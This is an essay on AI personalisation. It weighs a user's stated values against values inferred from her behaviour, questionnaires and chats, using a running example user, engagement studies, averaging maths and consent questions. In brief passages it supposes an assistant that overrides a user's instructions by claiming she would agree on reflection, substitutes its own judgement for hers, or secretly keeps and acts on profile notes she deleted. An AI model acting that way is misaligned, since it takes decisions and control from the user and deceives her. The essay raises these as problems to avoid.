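One rule is that what the user has written prevails over what the assistant infers, because the user wrote it for the assistant and can read and change it. Otherwise, the assistant could set aside any instruction because of an inference the user has never seen.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) discusses a deeper reason from the philosopher Casey Doyle, who argues that it is up to each person what she believes, wants and intends. A system that infers Dana's wishes from the behaviour of similar users treats her as a member of a group, although she is entitled to be an exception.

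The usual objection to relying on stated values is that nobody can foresee every case an instruction will cover. A more troubling one is that following a person's words can take decisions away from them. When users in Cahyono's experiment explicitly asked for simplicity, models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 15% to 55% of answers to questions that depend on the user's values, even though the users hadn't asked the models to choose for them.

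A defender can reply that the models misread the request, and that an assistant should follow what a person means. Gabriel makes this move from instructions to intentions, and it seems right. But working out what Dana means by "challenge my assumptions" requires other evidence about her, so her chats and questionnaire become relevant again for interpreting her request.

The reply doesn't cover people who clearly ask an assistant to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Some who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases of the problems the researchers looked for occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers also accept that deferring to someone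 else can be a legitimate choice. Regret shows that people can use their authority badly, but not that they should lose it. It may still justify warning users or asking what they would like to say themselves.

### Behaviour as the better predictor

The case for following behaviour is that people often describe themselves inaccurately. In the gambling experiment, past choices predicted new ones slightly better than written instructions did. Behaviour also reflects preferences that Dana would never think to write down, and it can change as she changes, without any effort on her part. If she says she welcomes criticism but closes the chat every time the assistant criticises her plans, she may not welcome it much.

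A user who closes a chat after receiving criticism may have found the criticism good and left to think about it. Brown gives six explanations for why somebody might watch a video for twelve seconds. For example, the viewer may enjoy such videos, think they are a waste of time, hate this one, or not be watching at all because her spouse is talking to her. A system that records only the twelve seconds will recommend more of the same in every case.

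The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires helps explain why the difference between stated and inferred values matters. Notes from Pomona College quote his 1971 definition of a first-order desire as a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt thought the ability to form such desires was distinctively human. Dana may enjoy hearing that her plans are excellent and wish she enjoyed it less. Her behaviour would show which desire she acted on, but not which one she wanted to act on. "Challenge my assumptions" looks like an attempt to support her wish to enjoy praise less.

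Stated values do not always express second-order desires either. Someone can recognise herself in a PVQ item about public image and dislike that she cares about it. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and doesn't endorse that motive. If Dana were like the lawyer, her high tradition score might partly reflect a motive she would rather not have.

Second-order desires can also conflict. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt later took up this problem, asking which of these attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. Dana might want to care less about her career and also want to stop feeling guilty about her ambition. In that case, there may be no settled answer for any source to reveal.

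### Why more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a company that only wants happy users can harm them by assuming that they want whatever they consume. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

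In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a side that plans ahead. After each post or video, the planning side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may keep her on the platform, with probability p for each further item. An item is worth v on average while the planning side is interested, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. If she uses the platform at all, the expected results are:

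number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. A user views five items on average and gains 5 units of benefit. If more interesting content raises q to 5/6, she views six items and gains 6. If content that is harder to put down raises p to 0.5 instead, she also views six items but gains only 4. The company sees the same increase in use either way. If p rises to 0.85, the expected benefit becomes negative and she stops using the platform, although her use had been growing until then.

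Kleinberg and colleagues treat only the preferences of a user's planning side, not the impulsive side, as what the user actually wants. That is plausible for eating potato chips but less so for choosing a career. A person can plan for years to become a director, then notice how she spends her free time and realize she would rather teach. She would then be using her behaviour to correct her plan. The model does allow for content that appeals to both sides, so it does not imply that companies should ignore how people use their products.

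Some behaviour is an attempt at self-control. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 16%. Setting a limit is probably better evidence of what these people wanted than the scrolling it was meant to stop.

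### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, without knowing which list it came from.

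| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so selecting for engagement was not entirely at odds with their wishes. But when it came to politics, the algorithm chose tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, and by that measure alone it would have looked successful.

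Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Following what people say they want therefore had its own drawback, though it might be smaller on a real platform, with far more than 20 tweets to choose from. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study measured only immediate reactions.

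These results may not fully apply to assistants. The "stated preferences" were judgments of tweets people had just read, so they resemble the ratings in PRISM more than a questionnaire or a standing instruction. Dana also tells her assistant what she wants with every request, while Twitter had to guess what to show her. Twitter could only choose among posts other people had written, whereas an assistant can adjust every sentence to her reactions.

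Developers often train assistants on ratings, which are more deliberate than time spent on a tweet but can also mislead. Sharma and colleagues flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed value judgements or important decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings don't show whether users really wanted to defer to Claude or liked in the moment something they would later regret.

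### A stable profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a validated profile is stable enough to guide advice on decisions that Dana has never faced. If she fills in the questionnaire before she starts using the assistant, it would also give the developer a record of her values from before the assistant could influence them. A system that learns from her reactions to its advice is partly measuring its own influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, especially when they had been unsure.

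Dana's tradition score is evidence that family customs matter to her, but it doesn't follow that she wants an assistant to bring them up when she asks about work. Gabriel points out that studying what people do or believe isn't enough to work out what ought to happen. PRISM participants also disagreed widely about whether an AI should reflect their values at all. Since Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not aim for answers that users agree with, they need some argument besides the stability of a user's profile for why advice should match that profile.

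Stability can even be a drawback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by adopting a new way of life. If Dana were trying to become less bound by her family's expectations, an assistant that prioritised her old profile would keep steering her back towards those expectations. A developer could sensibly let her retake the questionnaire whenever she thought the profile was out of date, but then her own judgement would have final authority over the profile.

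### What a person would endorse on reflection

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that neither stated preferences nor those revealed by choices should be an assistant's ultimate target, because preferences follow from people's values and reasons and change with context, learning and social pressure. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet a standard for what a good assistant does. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a user wants and avoid carrying a preference from one context into another. When options are hard to compare, it would help the user choose without pretending to know which is best. It would sometimes put the user's values ahead of an immediate request, but would not manipulate those values. The user's preferences would remain important evidence about how to help.

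Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standard for what a good assistant does, which they distinguish from each user's preferences. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If Dana asks only how to negotiate her new salary, mentioning her parents could count as respecting her values or as ignoring her request. A developer who controlled the standard could use it to justify either interpretation.

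A more personal standard is what Dana would endorse after reflection, which is close to Gabriel's informed preferences. This standard helps explain when each source should count for more. An instruction she wrote calmly is better evidence than one she typed in anger, and a deliberate choice is better than a click. A questionnaire answer counts for little if she misread the item.

A drawback of relying on what a user would endorse on reflection is that nobody can observe it. An assistant could override almost any instruction by claiming that she would agree if she thought about it longer, and she could not prove otherwise. Even when her stated and inferred values agree, they may differ from what she would endorse. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. A woman who has never expected a promotion may not apply for one,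 may say on a questionnaire that success matters little to her, and may ask an assistant only for help with routine tasks.

Reflection can also create a preference instead of uncovering one. In Brown's example, the lawyer might start to want to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the same idea and uses dialogue to help people form preferences about how an AI should act. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer is an intervention. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. An assistant could ask Dana how she would feel about missing the family holidays, or how she would feel in ten years about having turned the job down, and the choice of question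 might influence her answer. If she took the assistant's advice to move and was later glad, that would also be weak evidence, because the move would have changed her.

An assistant can't avoid all such influence, but it can ask her both questions and leave the conclusion to her. Sharma and colleagues give a reason to prefer this to calculating the answer for her. They argue that people have to discover their own values, so even a well-meaning assistant can disempower her by substituting its judgement for hers.

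### Averaging the sources

If all three sources are evidence about one underlying value, an assistant could also combine them statistically. Suppose Dana's questionnaire gives a centred score of +0.8 for tradition, with an error variance of 0.25, and her chats give −0.2, with an error variance of 0.75. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise estimate counts for more:

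combined score = (0.8/0.25 − 0.2/0.75) / (1/0.25 + 1/0.75) = 2.93/5.33 = 0.55

The questionnaire gets three quarters of the weight. The combined variance is 1/5.33, or about 0.19, lower than that of either source. These weights are best if both sources measure the same thing, neither is biased, and their errors are independent.

Now suppose that Dana's true score is 0.8 and the chat estimate is one point too low on average, because she seldom discusses her family with the assistant. The combined score of 0.55 is then worse than the questionnaire score alone. More chats would make it worse. If they reduced the chat variance to 0.05 but left the bias unchanged, the combined score would fall to −0.03 with a standard error of only 0.20, so the wrong score would look precise.

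A developer cannot detect the bias from the two original scores alone. They differ by 1.0, which is the standard deviation that random error alone would produce in the difference (the square root of 0.25 + 0.75). The developer would need other evidence, such as a study of how far scores inferred from chat underestimate tradition in many people. The questionnaire could be biased too, if Dana rated tradition highly because it sounded admirable.

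Averaging also fails if the sources measure different things. Dana may value tradition at +0.8 in her life as a whole and −0.2 at the office. Both estimates would then be correct, but their weighted average of 0.55 would describe her in neither setting. An assistant that used it would give tradition too much weight in her pay negotiations and slightly too little in advice about the holidays. The promotion affects both settings, so the assistant would have to discuss the conflict, which the average doesn't show.

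Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle who has authority over the profile. If Dana writes "leave my family out of it when I ask about work", she is deciding how the assistant may use the value she places on tradition, not estimating how strong it is, so her sentence doesn't belong in the average. She could give the same instruction while agreeing that the score was right.

### When a question is worth asking

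When the sources conflict, the assistant can ask Dana which reading is right. Constant questions would be tiresome, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Value of Information* (2026) takes one from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected benefit of acting after the answer − expected benefit of acting now − cost of asking

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Dana wants her parents' needs to count in advice about the promotion. Advice that matches her wishes is worth 10 units and advice that doesn't is worth nothing, so following the assistant's best guess would be worth 7 on average. If she gives a reliable answer, the advice will be worth 10, so asking adds 3. That is worthwhile if the time and irritation of answering take away 0.5 units. With the same uncertainty about the tone of a routine email, where a match is worth only 1 unit, asking would add 0.3, which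 is less than the 0.5 it takes away.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested a method of this kind on planning household tasks. It satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked a fifth as many questions. The method also accounted for cases where asking first was inefficient because users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, which *SpecEval* (2025) quotes, makes a similar exception for mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as an incorrect financial transaction.

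The benefit of asking a question is hard to calculate for a life decision, because the assistant has to assume how much it would matter to neglect Dana's parents, and that is part of what it doesn't know. A developer who undervalued family obligations would build an assistant that seldom asked about them. When Dana wants advice, it is often simpler for the assistant to describe both priorities and let her weigh them, which requires neither a question nor a guess. If she asks it to send the acceptance email, it has to act on one reading of her priorities, and a wrong guess would do much more harm.

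### Consent to a profile

Dana may agree to let an assistant read an email without expecting it to draw conclusions about her values. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants help with a note asking for sick leave. The model could infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health, none of which she has stated. Consent to share a text is weaker than it looks because people struggle to foresee what a model can infer from it.

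The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Participants reacted with more curiosity than distress, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable inferences misrepresented the participants, while others were accurate but were things they wanted hidden or didn't think the system needed. Participants were generally comfortable with the model's provider using the inferences, but much less so with advertisers and other companies' apps using them. People who volunteer their chat histories for research are probably more relaxed about this than most, so users in general may be more uncomfortable.

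It would be better to require consent before an assistant keeps an inference after the conversation or shares it outside the service than to require it before any inference. The stricter rule would make an assistant nearly useless, since even understanding a request involves inferring what the person wants. Dana could accept that the assistant recognises her anxiety about a meeting, refuse to let it store "anxious about authority", and separately refuse to let an advertiser see that label.

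### The right to correct

The clearest reason to let Dana correct an inferred profile is that it can contain errors only she is likely to notice. A wrong profile can also mislead her about herself. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose social media feed fills with content for conservative Muslims. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sees less of her family, but the content could be due to the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommendation systems to give users explanations as well as control. An assistant could link each inference to the messages behind it, as Monteiro and colleagues' research tool did.

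Users may make a profile less accurate by correcting it, for instance if Dana deletes a true but unflattering note that she avoids conflict. They may also fail to correct a profile when they should, since some participants in the month-long chat study accepted conclusions that had no evidence behind them. Doyle objects to people deferring to an algorithm about their own minds. Brown replies that they can reasonably treat its output as one piece of evidence and then decide for themselves.

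Dana's correction may flatter her, so the system has good reason to show her the evidence and tell her how the change will affect her advice, but it should not refuse the change on that ground. It also should not keep the deleted note and secretly act on it, because she would then only appear to have control. Her authority over the profile has limits where it affects others. She can tell the assistant to ignore her parents' wishes when it advises her, but that would not entitle her to its help in deceiving them.

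### Using values to persuade

A profile that helps an assistant advise Dana would also help someone persuade her. A recruiter who knew her tradition score could present the promotion as a way to provide for her parents. She might well welcome this pitch, since participants in the experiment with three advice chatbots most often chose the one that used their own values to argue for the opposite option.

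Evidence on whether personalized messages are more persuasive is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages tailored to personality or values outperformed generic ones, but also large studies that found little benefit over a strong generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did consistently worse than generic ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalized its messages.

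Most experiments on persuasion by language models test a single message, according to the meta-analysis, while an assistant may talk to Dana every day for years. Small effects could add up over that time, or she could learn to recognise and resist them. The single-message experiments can't show which is more likely.

A stronger reply is that good advisers also give reasons that matter to the person they advise. If the assistant suggests that Dana ask for the holiday weeks off because her family counts on her, it is using her values to influence her, and she would probably be grateful. A ban on value-based arguments would prevent this too. Brown describes an account on which manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities to serve somebody else's ends. By that account, a recruiter's pitch that secretly used Dana's profile would be manipulative, but the holiday suggestion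 would not, because it is open and serves her own ends.

This supports a rule that a company may use the profile to advise Dana, but not to sell her things or share it with others who would. The rule would be easier to enforce against advertisers than against the company itself. The company also gains if she keeps subscribing, and its assistant could use the same profile to persuade her to stay.
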